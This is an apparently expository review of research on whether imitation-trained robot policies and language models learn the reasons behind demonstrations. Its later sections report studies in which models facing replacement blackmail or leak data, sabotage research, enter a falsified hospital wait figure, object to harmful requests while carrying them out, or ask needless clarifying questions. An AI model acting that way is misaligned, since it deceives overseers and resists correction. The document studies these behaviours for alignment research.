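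The paper traces these failures to a loss of understanding as engineers shrink pretrained models to run on robots, and it cites question-answering scores as evidence. On a test of locating things in images, the model InternVL-3.5 scored 27.5 with 8 billion parameters and 6.0 with 2 billion. Further training on image and robot data raised the smaller model's score to 29.5, but restricting it to one low-resolution image, as fast robot control often requires, cut the score to 7.5. These results show that a robot's pretrained part may fail to register the demonstrator's reason, but nobody examined the internals of the three tested policies to check whether this is why they failed.

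### Seeing an object and reaching elsewhere

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, come closest to locating the failure. They ran two tests on six policies trained on LIBERO and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the second, they kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it.

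When the request changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task. SmolVLA had been unaffected by the camera angle, so resistance to one cue doesn't carry over to another. The three policies of the $\pi$ family did respond to the new request, but the new object's name mostly led them to where that object had been in training, regardless of what was there now.

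The bound on the instruction also applies with the roles of instruction and position exchanged. A policy that ignores where the object is loses at most $H(\text{position} \mid \text{instruction})$, which is tiny if the butter is always in the same spot.

When the requested object moved, five of the six policies almost always closed the gripper where the object had been. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did the same but reached the object in 42 of 200 trials, or 29 excluding those where some other habit might have led it there. To find out whether the policies had failed to find the object or had found it and gone elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network draws information from another. They measured which parts of the image the network drew on when processing the object's name.

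All three $\pi$ policies build on PaliGemma, in which attention from the words "wine bottle" followed the bottle to its new position. This was also true of $\pi_{0.5}$, but not of $\pi_0$ or $\pi_0$-FAST, which had lost the link during their earlier training on robot data, before they were trained on LIBERO. Turning PaliGemma into these two robot policies appears to have removed its ability to find the bottle.

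Attention shows only that information may flow, as the penalty on $\pi_0$'s use of the image made clear, so the researchers separately blocked the two routes by which an instruction can reach the arm in $\pi_{0.5}$. One route goes through the image, where the words pick out the object, and the other goes directly from the words to the action. Blocking the route through the image reduced the 29 reaches to 0, while blocking the direct route increased them to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

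$\pi_{0.5}$ represents where the object is, and training has connected that representation to the arm, since blocking the route had an effect. But when the object isn't in its usual place, the arm usually goes to the remembered location anyway. In Davidson's terms, the policy has the demonstrator's reason but mostly acts on something else. Training never required it to choose between the butter and the butter's usual place, because the two were always together in the recordings.

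If the reason is there but too weak, one can try to strengthen it. At each step $\pi_{0.5}$ computes a velocity $v$ by which to adjust its planned movement. Let $v_g$ be the change in $v$ due to the route through the image, and $v_d$ the change due to the direct route, each measured by blocking the route and subtracting. The researchers replaced $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v + 5 v_g - v_d$$

When objects in the Object group were moved, the rate at which the policy reached the requested one rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its task completion rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, with no further training. Performance on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The policy had never reached the milk carton in 50 trials and now did so in 46. Results did not improve for the barbecue sauce, whose name had not picked out the right object to begin with.

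An earlier method that amplifies the instruction as a whole did worse. It reduced reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 of 50 trials to 5, and the gripper usually closed on the butter, which stood where the soup used to be. Strengthening an instruction's effect on a policy helps only if the instruction affects the policy for the right reason. The researchers who built the repair knew through which route it did so because they had first moved the objects.

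### Repairs during training

Other groups change how the policy learns. LangForce, the method that gives Lian and colleagues' paper its name, rewards the policy for actions that the instruction makes more probable. In idealized form, it adds to the training objective the quantity

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)}$$

where the numerator is the action's probability given the scene and the instruction, and the denominator its probability given the scene alone. An action with probability 0.6 in both cases earns nothing. One that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 when the policy reads the instruction earns $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. In the simulator where the ordinary policy had succeeded in 55.2% of trials, LangForce reached 66.5%. On a real arm asked to pick up a block in a color absent from training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30.

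In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the part of the network that produces actions. This part usually starts with random weights, learns the easy link between scene and movement, and sends back corrections that damage the pretrained part. They therefore train the action part first on images without instructions, then add the instructions and train the whole network together. The first stage produces a policy that acts on the scene alone, which is the failure the bound concerns. But by the second stage, the action part should already be able to produce movements and can learn from the instructions which one to choose.

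Their most useful experiment compares the same design with and without this first stage. Adding the stage raised success at picking up objects absent from training from 56% to 84%, and success with unfamiliar containers from 66% to 92%.

They also tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO, the version of LIBERO that moves objects or changes the request. Averaged over all the changes, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 11% of trials, LangForce in 14% and APT in 27%. LangForce's small average gain combines two large differences in opposite directions. It succeeded in 48% of Spatial trials with a changed request, compared with 1% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but in 4% of Goal trials with moved objects, compared with 38% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of this. But one would expect this pattern if a method strengthened the whole effect of the instruction, including any locations the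 policy had memorized for it.

APT may have a milder form of the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, it reached the requested object more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ if the request had changed (50.1% against 44.6%) but less often if the object had moved (54.9% against 62.6%). This is hard to reconcile with the APT paper, in which APT did better than $\pi_{0.5}$ on moved objects in the Spatial group (62% against 20%). Zhang and colleagues report 45.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$ in that test, so the two setups must differ in some way that affects the results.

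A third repair, called DILL, tries to change what the policy gets from the image. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to give matching descriptions of a video clip however they alter its viewpoint, background, camera or image quality. The policy then learns to predict the encoder's description of the next few moments and bases its action partly on that prediction.

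In a test with swapped camera positions, much like the one with SmolVLA, the basic policy without DILL never completed the instructed task and scored 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, for doing the other task. Adding DILL raised success to 0.58 and lowered that score to 0.05. On a wider set of visual changes, DILL averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best rival. Its lead came from changed cameras, where it scored 68.4% to the rival's 10.4%, and from noisy images. The rival did better with changed lighting and backgrounds.

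DILL works by specifying what the policy should disregard. Its designers, not the pretrained model, judged that viewpoint, background and the other listed factors were irrelevant. That is true of picking up a spoon but might be false of another task. Scrubbing also needed people to label the tasks, and the reweighted velocities needed people to find the right route. In each case, someone who already knew the demonstrator's reason, or at least some of the things that weren't the reason, helped the policy toward it.

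### When predicting the future changes what an imitator learns

DILL is one of a growing number of policies that predict what will happen next before they act. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that prediction alone doesn't make a policy understand what its actions are for.

An imitated world-action model first predicts a future $y$ from the history $h$, and then infers the action $a$ that goes with that future. It learns both steps from demonstrations. If it learns them perfectly and samples from its predictions, the probability that it takes action $a$ is

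$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y) = p(a \mid h)$$

The right side is what plain cloning learns. The detour through the future cancels out.

Suppose people in the recordings pick up a cup by the handle 80% of the time and by the rim 20% of the time. For this robot hand, the handle works in 50% of attempts and the rim in 90%. The model should predict success with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. The probability that the grip was the handle is $0.40/0.58 \approx 0.69$ given success and $0.40/0.42 \approx 0.95$ given failure. Averaging these, weighted by the probability of each outcome, gives 0.80, so the model reaches for the handle as often as the people did, even though the rim works better. If the model always conditioned its action on success, it would still choose the handle 69% of the time, because most people who succeeded had used the handle.

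A system that predicts what would happen under each action behaves differently. It estimates $P(Y \mid h, do(a))$ as 0.5 for the handle and 0.9 for the rim, so it chooses the rim. Yu identifies this comparison of the consequences of possible actions as the real difference. In this example, a perfectly trained world-action model contains the figures needed for the comparison, and a planner could extract them with Bayes' rule, but the usual way of running the model never extracts them.

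The extraction works only if the demonstrators sometimes tried each action and nothing hidden influenced both their choice and the result, as happened in the example of the shorts and the ice cream. Yu constructs a case with two actions in which no method that uses only recordings can guarantee choosing the better one, but a single informative trial shows which it is.

These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, predicting the future can still help an imitator learn faster or find better features, so the results don't contradict DILL's gains. But they do rule out one explanation of those gains, that a policy has a goal because it was trained to predict the demonstrator's next few moments. The planner that takes the cup by the rim learns about cups from the demonstrators, but it has a goal only because it also has a score for outcomes, which Yu assumes the designer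 has supplied.

### A general model at the controls

The strongest evidence for the reply comes from a model that was not trained to imitate the robot demonstrations. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they could use only through its interface and could not retrain. A program converted the model's written outputs, typically a target position for the gripper, into arm movements. The researchers chose the LIBERO-Plus tasks on which a trained $\pi_{0.5}$ did worst. LIBERO-Plus is a version of LIBERO with altered viewpoints and starting positions.

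On one of them, putting a mug into a microwave, Astra succeeded in 94.8% of trials. An operator then corrected Astra during practice runs, and a program recorded in its prompt where each correction began and ended. Success on separate test runs rose to 99.6%. The paper's summary credits this figure to "prompt engineering alone", which is fair in that nobody changed the model's weights, but the prompts contained a person's corrections. On a harder task from another collection, attaching a camera to a tripod, the same procedure raised Astra's success rate from 0% to 50%.

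The 94.8% is the more relevant figure here. It shows that a pretrained model can recognize what a request is about, find the objects named in it from unfamiliar angles and direct an arm to act on it, with no training on these demonstrations. This is serious evidence that pretrained models represent such reasons and can act on them in new situations. The comparison with $\pi_{0.5}$ is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose the tasks because that policy had failed at them.

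The result can't show that cloning connects a model's understanding to its actions, because Astra was not trained by cloning on these tasks. Astra never had a chance to learn that the butter is always on the left, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ did, and it learned the location while keeping the ability to see the butter. The two results are consistent, because a model can have usable understanding and still learn from narrow demonstrations to act on something else.

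Astra's goal for the mug came from the request in its prompt, not from the people who recorded the LIBERO demonstrations. Its readiness to carry out requests comes from OpenAI's training, which may have included a good deal of imitation of other people doing other things. Having Astra put mugs into microwaves can't show whether that earlier imitation passed on anyone's goals, so the original question remains open.

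A direct test of the reply would train a model as capable as Astra to imitate recordings in which a camera angle or a fixed position reveals the task, then give it instructions that conflict with that cue. Better scores on general tests didn't protect the policies in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment from relying on such cues, but those policies used far weaker models, and it's hard to guess how a much stronger one would do. It might treat the camera angle as irrelevant, or it might be better than a weaker model at detecting that the angle predicts what the operator does next.

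## Whether stating the reasons changes what imitators learn

A demonstrator can also explain their choices. The operator who moves a robot's arm toward the spoon could say that someone asked for the spoon, and a driver could say that the car stopped because of a pedestrian, not because of the lamp on the dashboard. If the choices alone are consistent with several reasons, stating the reasons might determine which ones an imitator learns.

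### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues tried this with language models in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), write a document, generally called a model spec, that sets out how their models should behave and often why. Li and colleagues trained a model on a large, varied collection of machine-written documents that discuss its spec. They did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on example responses.

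Their simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. They wrote two specs for the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained the preferences as a liking for affordable, easily available things, and the other as a liking for things associated with American culture. They trained each copy on documents about a different spec, then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on chat transcripts that expressed the preferences.

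When the researchers then asked about other topics, the copy with the affordability documents favored cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. Control models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese transcripts, showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the transcripts.

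The transcripts fit either explanation, and also a third, that the speaker likes these cheeses and has no wider values. The cloning loss can't distinguish between the three because they all predict the same words about cheese. Two imitators of the same choices then chose differently elsewhere, and the difference came from outside the demonstrations. This result directly tests the claim that choices alone don't reveal which reasons produced them.

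No demonstrator in the experiment liked the cheeses for either reason. The researchers invented both explanations, and each model picked up the one in its documents. A demonstrator who misdescribed their own motives could presumably pass on the wrong ones in the same way.

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents were rewarded for picking the odd one out among several objects. In training, that object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object had the odd color, another the odd shape and another the odd texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color. Agents also trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85%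 of the time, although the rewards were the same. But an agent that predicts explanations about shape also has to learn to perceive shape, so the explanations may have helped mainly by making the feature easier to use.

### What the documents add to the demonstrations

Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns next, or they might change what it learns from the cheese transcripts. Only the second effect would mean that a stated reason alters the lesson of a demonstration. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured that effect separately. Let $T(m, d)$ be how strongly a model shows the value, where $m$ is 1 if it trained on the documents and $d$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese transcripts. Their measure is

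$$I = T(1,1) - T(0,1) - T(1,0) + T(0,0)$$

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.45 with the transcripts, 0.55 with the documents and 0.75 with both. If the two effects only added up, it would score 0.60 with both. The measure $I$ is the extra 0.15 that the model gains from the combination.

| Model | $I$ for affordability | $I$ for America |
|---|---|---|
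| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, and a seventh (Gemma's for America) is borderline. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, the America documents changed what it learned, but the affordability documents did not. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the data and ran each condition once, so individual values may be inaccurate, but the effect looks small and unreliable at this scale. The point about underdetermination holds even where $I$ is zero, because two models then express the same tastes in cheese but still hold different values.

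A positive $I$ doesn't show that a model treats affordability as its reason for liking cream cheese. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin et al., 2026) found a similar pattern using documents that merely put two behaviors side by side. One of its fictional characters loves owls and acacia trees, and nothing about owls explains a fondness for acacias. After a model was trained on the documents, fine-tuning it on question-and-answer pairs to name the owl as its favorite animal also led it to name the acacia as its favorite tree. Across three characters and two models, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It never appeared after the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone. When one of the models learned to prefer eagles instead of owls, it named the acacia only 9% of the time.

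The associations even formed chains. In the training documents, one character explained science in the style of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships, while another discouraged human friendships and recommended whisky. A model trained on documents about both, then fine-tuned only on the rubber-duck style, recommended whisky in 64% of responses. So the Llama models could have generalized from liking cream cheese to liking cheap furniture because their documents attributed both preferences to the same character. Association is enough to explain Li and colleagues' result, though more may be involved.

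### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested a situation closer to what developers worry about. In it, a model manages a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can resist by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user and included no email and no threat of replacement.

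The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, used fine-tuning examples with written-out reasoning but no midtraining documents. The table shows how often the models did something harmful. Baines and colleagues later remeasured the same released models.

| Model | Measured by | Before | Reasoned examples only | Documents and reasoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Li and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
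| Qwen2.5-32B | Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference on the older model. On Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the examples, and the documents added only about three points in the second measurement. Both methods state reasons, so this comparison doesn't test reasons against bare choices. It suggests that documents can supply something that examples with reasoning lack, since on both models the documents plus examples without written reasoning also beat the reasoned examples alone.

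The gap narrowed when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the examples contained reasoning. With 80,000 examples, though, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions either way, so at that size the test can't show whether the two methods taught it the same thing.

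Li and colleagues then tested whether explanations do more than extra detail would. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules to match the second's length. Both longer specs reduced harmful behavior, but explaining the values did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explained values. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is the experiment's best evidence that explanation has an effect of its own, but it comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behavior.

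The training was also sensitive to contrary examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning responses for Qwen2.5 with responses that went against the spec, harmful behavior rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. At 20% contrary examples, harmful behavior in the model with the documents returned to its starting level of 67%.

### Demonstrations that give their reasons

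In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put the reasons into the demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4 did the harmful thing in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the assistant always declined the harmful option in situations much like the tests. The rate fell only to 15%.

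They then had a model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still declined in the new responses, but more often discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

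Training on thousands of correct choices in near-copies of the test removed about a third of the failures, while training on similar choices with an ethical explanation removed most of them. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the most effective instructions also called for openness, respect for rules and deference to human decisions, which may have changed the assistant's conduct as well. Some of the plain refusals also gave reasons, though briefer ones.

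In a second dataset, which was less like the tests, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of data closer to the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the responses. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to more closely fit Anthropic's spec, which the company calls a constitution. Without this step, the rate of harmful behavior was 19%, hardly better than before training.

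Copying actions can't easily explain the advice result, because none of these transcripts showed an assistant turning down a chance to benefit itself by causing harm. The model may have learned principles from advising others and applied them to itself. It may also have associated good advice with a character who behaves well, just as it associated the owl-lover with acacias. Either way, training on advice generalized beyond the situations in the data much better than training on plain refusals did.

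### Documents with weaker effects

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reported mostly negative results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios that show an AI behaving well and state its reasons for rejecting the alternative. They trained a second copy on scenarios in which the AI behaves badly, and a third copy received neither set. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

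On multiple-choice questions close to the scenarios, the three copies ranked as expected, though the differences were small. On most tests of ordinary chat, the copy trained on good behavior and the copy trained on bad behavior did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad behavior did best. On tests with tools and longer tasks, the three were indistinguishable on average.

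That second copy is a control that the cheese experiment and the Claude work lack. If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the reasons in the stories can't explain the benefit. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any documents on the subject may make it more salient to the model.

The OpenAI study doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because it left out the fine-tuning on good examples. On the Qwen models, documents alone had fallen far short of documents combined with that fine-tuning. The study is harder to reconcile with another finding by Kutasov and colleagues. Documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% after only general chat training, and in a separate experiment the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents described the model's own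 intended character in detail, whereas OpenAI's were stories about various AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior, and OpenAI's did not. Either difference might matter, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, using a list of desirable traits instead of a full spec. Fine-tuning on example chats improved the model on all four safety tests, and midtraining improved it on most of them. The team worked for many weeks before midtraining produced a positive result. Its early midtrained models could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

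The team also produced a small copycat when they tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests. They trained it on examples of assistants doing so, and it began to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but the dataset contained too few clear requests to show that vagueness was the reason for asking. Gopher's needless question about 6 + 2 came from the same kind of gap.

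### Side effects of teaching one value

If a model learned a value in the way its description suggests, one could predict from the description what else would change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this in October 2026. They fine-tuned four base models on single values taken from Anthropic's constitution, using 49 values in the main comparison, and measured how each model then stood on 66. The tests were scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model sided with some value in a fraction $a$ of its scenarios before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

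$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If a model sides with honesty 60% of the time before training on some other value and 70% of the time afterward, it scores 0.25 for honesty. If it drops from 60% to 45%, it scores −0.25.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other. The correlation was 0.05, when the best any similarity measure could have achieved was about 0.89. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The descriptions were compared using a small language model designed to compare sentences, and the crudeness of that tool may explain part of the weak result. But the same tool predicted the effects considerably better when it compared sample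 responses. So what a model learns from training on a value seems to depend more on the behavior in the examples than on how the value is worded. Developers who state a reason carefully can't assume that the model will apply it to new cases as a human reader would.

### Acting on a reason and voicing it

Baines and colleagues ran a tidier version of the cheese experiment in an invented world where a model assigns trading runs to crews. Some documents described clerks who follow a fairness charter that never mentions cost, and others described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. All models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the two policies agree. On later assignments where the policies disagreed, the model given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

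The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. Cloning should push in this direction, since always picking the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 assignments, while the charter fits only 98%. Surprisingly, when asked about the charter in conversation, the model still recited it, endorsed it and preferred rule-following to profit about as often as before. Another model with the charter documents practiced the assignments by reinforcement learning with written reasoning. It often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, before picking the cheapest crew anyway. It isn't clear whether it ignored the charter's rules or had forgotten some of them.

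The cloning loss helps to explain how words and choices can separate. Suppose a demonstration in situation $h$ gives a reason $r$ and then makes a choice $a$. Its loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log \pi(r, a \mid h) = -\log \pi(r \mid h) - \log \pi(a \mid h, r)$$

The first part rewards the model for stating the reason, and the second for making the choice after it. If every demonstration ends in a refusal, a model whose choice ignores $r$ does as well on the second part as one whose choice depends on it, just as a robot policy can ignore an instruction when the scene already reveals the task. The stated reason and the choice then always occur together in the data, like the brake lamp and braking. Acting for a reason requires the reason to cause the action, and training on such data can't guarantee that it will.

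Current models sometimes refuse or object to a harmful request while still acting on it. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive calls to software tools in response to harmful requests. In 8.57% of them, an automated judge found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside the harmful action. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and about 1% for several other models.

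*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what models judge right with what they do. In one scenario, a hospital administrator will lose a bonus, and perhaps a job, unless the average emergency wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. Asked as an observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered that the administrator should report the true figure. Placed in the administrator's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that qualified for the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its judgments, but Tulu 3, which a different group trained from the same underlying Llama model, did not. Later training therefore affects whether a model acts on its judgments.

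Stated reasons must sometimes affect the choice, though, because OLMo-3 and Llama took the wrong option less often after reasoning about the stakes than after an unrelated writing task of the same length. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm someone absent, reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to obey. The model had become more attentive to the rule but not to the people such rules usually protect.

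### Explanations that predict behavior

One can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted the answers to slightly different questions, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

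$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

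Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle and again spared the women.

Training can bring explanations and behavior closer together. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama model that said it would not produce discriminatory content and then, on request, argued that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. After they rewarded the model for descriptions that matched its behavior, an outside model that read the descriptions correctly predicted its refusals 92% of the time, up from 36%. When they instead rewarded behavior that matched the descriptions, failures on a standard test of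 harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models' explanations can stay accurate when their behavior changes. Models that had learned to explain their behavior on one set of questions later acquired new behavior on nonsense questions and explained it correctly 90.5% of the time, with no further training in explanation.

These results count against the view that models' explanations are unrelated to their behavior. But a model can accurately describe what it does without that description being a reason that guides its actions. The first half of the *Self-CTRL* experiment trained the descriptions to match the behavior, not the other way around. The lamp driver could truthfully report that it brakes when the lamp is on, and making that report more accurate would not make it care about pedestrians.

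### How to tell the difference

The most direct test is to change only the fact that a reason cites. If a model trained on the affordability documents says it prefers one chair because it's cheaper, a researcher can swap the two chairs' prices and ask again. A model that acts on affordability should change its choice. Unfamiliar chairs would work better than cheese, because a model that keeps choosing cream cheese after its price rises might only be repeating a habit that the transcripts strongly reinforced.

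Rastogi (2026) ran a test of this kind on small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* In one example, a model was asked which of several films had a director who died later, and its stated reason for rejecting one film was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't have this effect. In one version of the experiment, supplying the missing fact moved choices more than the irrelevant sentence did, but the difference wasn't clear in the other two. The most reliable finding was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when added to the option the model had rejected than to one it had never mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, one could easily mistake a reaction to any edit for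 a response to the stated reason.

Researchers can also vary a detail that should not matter, such as the AI's name. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though a name is no reason for or against sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in models trained on the constitution, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that had adopted the reasons as its own should give much the same answer to both questions and behave the same under any name.

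Making it more expensive to act on a reason shows how much that reason influences a model's choices. The model with the charter documents kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. After the 2% of contrary examples, it stopped choosing that crew as the price rose, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

A model could pass all of these tests and still be a matcher, whose final aim is to do what the character in its documents would do. To check, researchers could write documents about a character who values affordability but wrongly believes a certain brand is cheap, then show the model the real prices. A model that values affordability would choose another brand, while a matcher would still buy the brand the character thought was cheap.

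## Asking the demonstrator and intervening on the inputs

To test which of two explanations accounts for a choice, engineers need a situation in which the explanations predict different choices. They can also create such situations during training. If the demonstrator is still available, they can ask what the demonstrator would do in circumstances missing from the recordings. If not, they can sometimes change the imitator's inputs or how a run begins.

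### Asking about situations the imitator gets into

The standard way of asking is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and engineers clone a first imitator from the recording.
2. The imitator performs the task while a program records every situation it reaches.
3. The demonstrator says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
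4. Engineers add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new imitator on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

In the traffic light example, the first round produces the same 100-frame recording as before, on which the copycat makes 1 error and the policy that sometimes misreads the light makes 3. In the second round the copycat drives, and it stays stopped for 40 frames while the light is green. The driver, asked what to do in those frames, answers "throttle" for all 40. Over the 200 frames collected so far, the copycat makes 41 errors and the light-reading policy about 6, so training now favors the policy that reads the light, without anyone having had to work out that the previous action was the false cue.

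Ross and colleagues' guarantee concerns the total cost of a run. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected cost of letting policy $\pi$ act for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator. For a cloned policy that errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator reaches, the limit is the quadratic one given earlier:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

For a policy that errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself,

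$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100, and the second allows an extra cost of 1 if $u = 1$. Setting $u$ to 1 suits the traffic light, where one needless frame of braking wastes one frame. On a mountain road, one wrong turn of the wheel can ruin the rest of the run, so $u$ could be close to 100 and the second bound would be about as large as the first.

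DAgger finds a policy that satisfies the second bound, up to an added constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. But $\epsilon$ is a different error rate in each bound. In DAgger's guarantee, it is the lowest average error that any available policy achieves over the situations collected, which can be high. An imitator that couldn't see traffic lights would keep failing no matter how many questions the driver answered.

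Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Plain cloning did not improve as a human player supplied more laps, because the laps were similar and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 frames each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from farther back, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. The imitator's inputs included its last six actions, so it may also have been repeating its own earlier behavior. DAgger helped whichever the cause, because it collected the planner's actions for the places where Mario was stuck.

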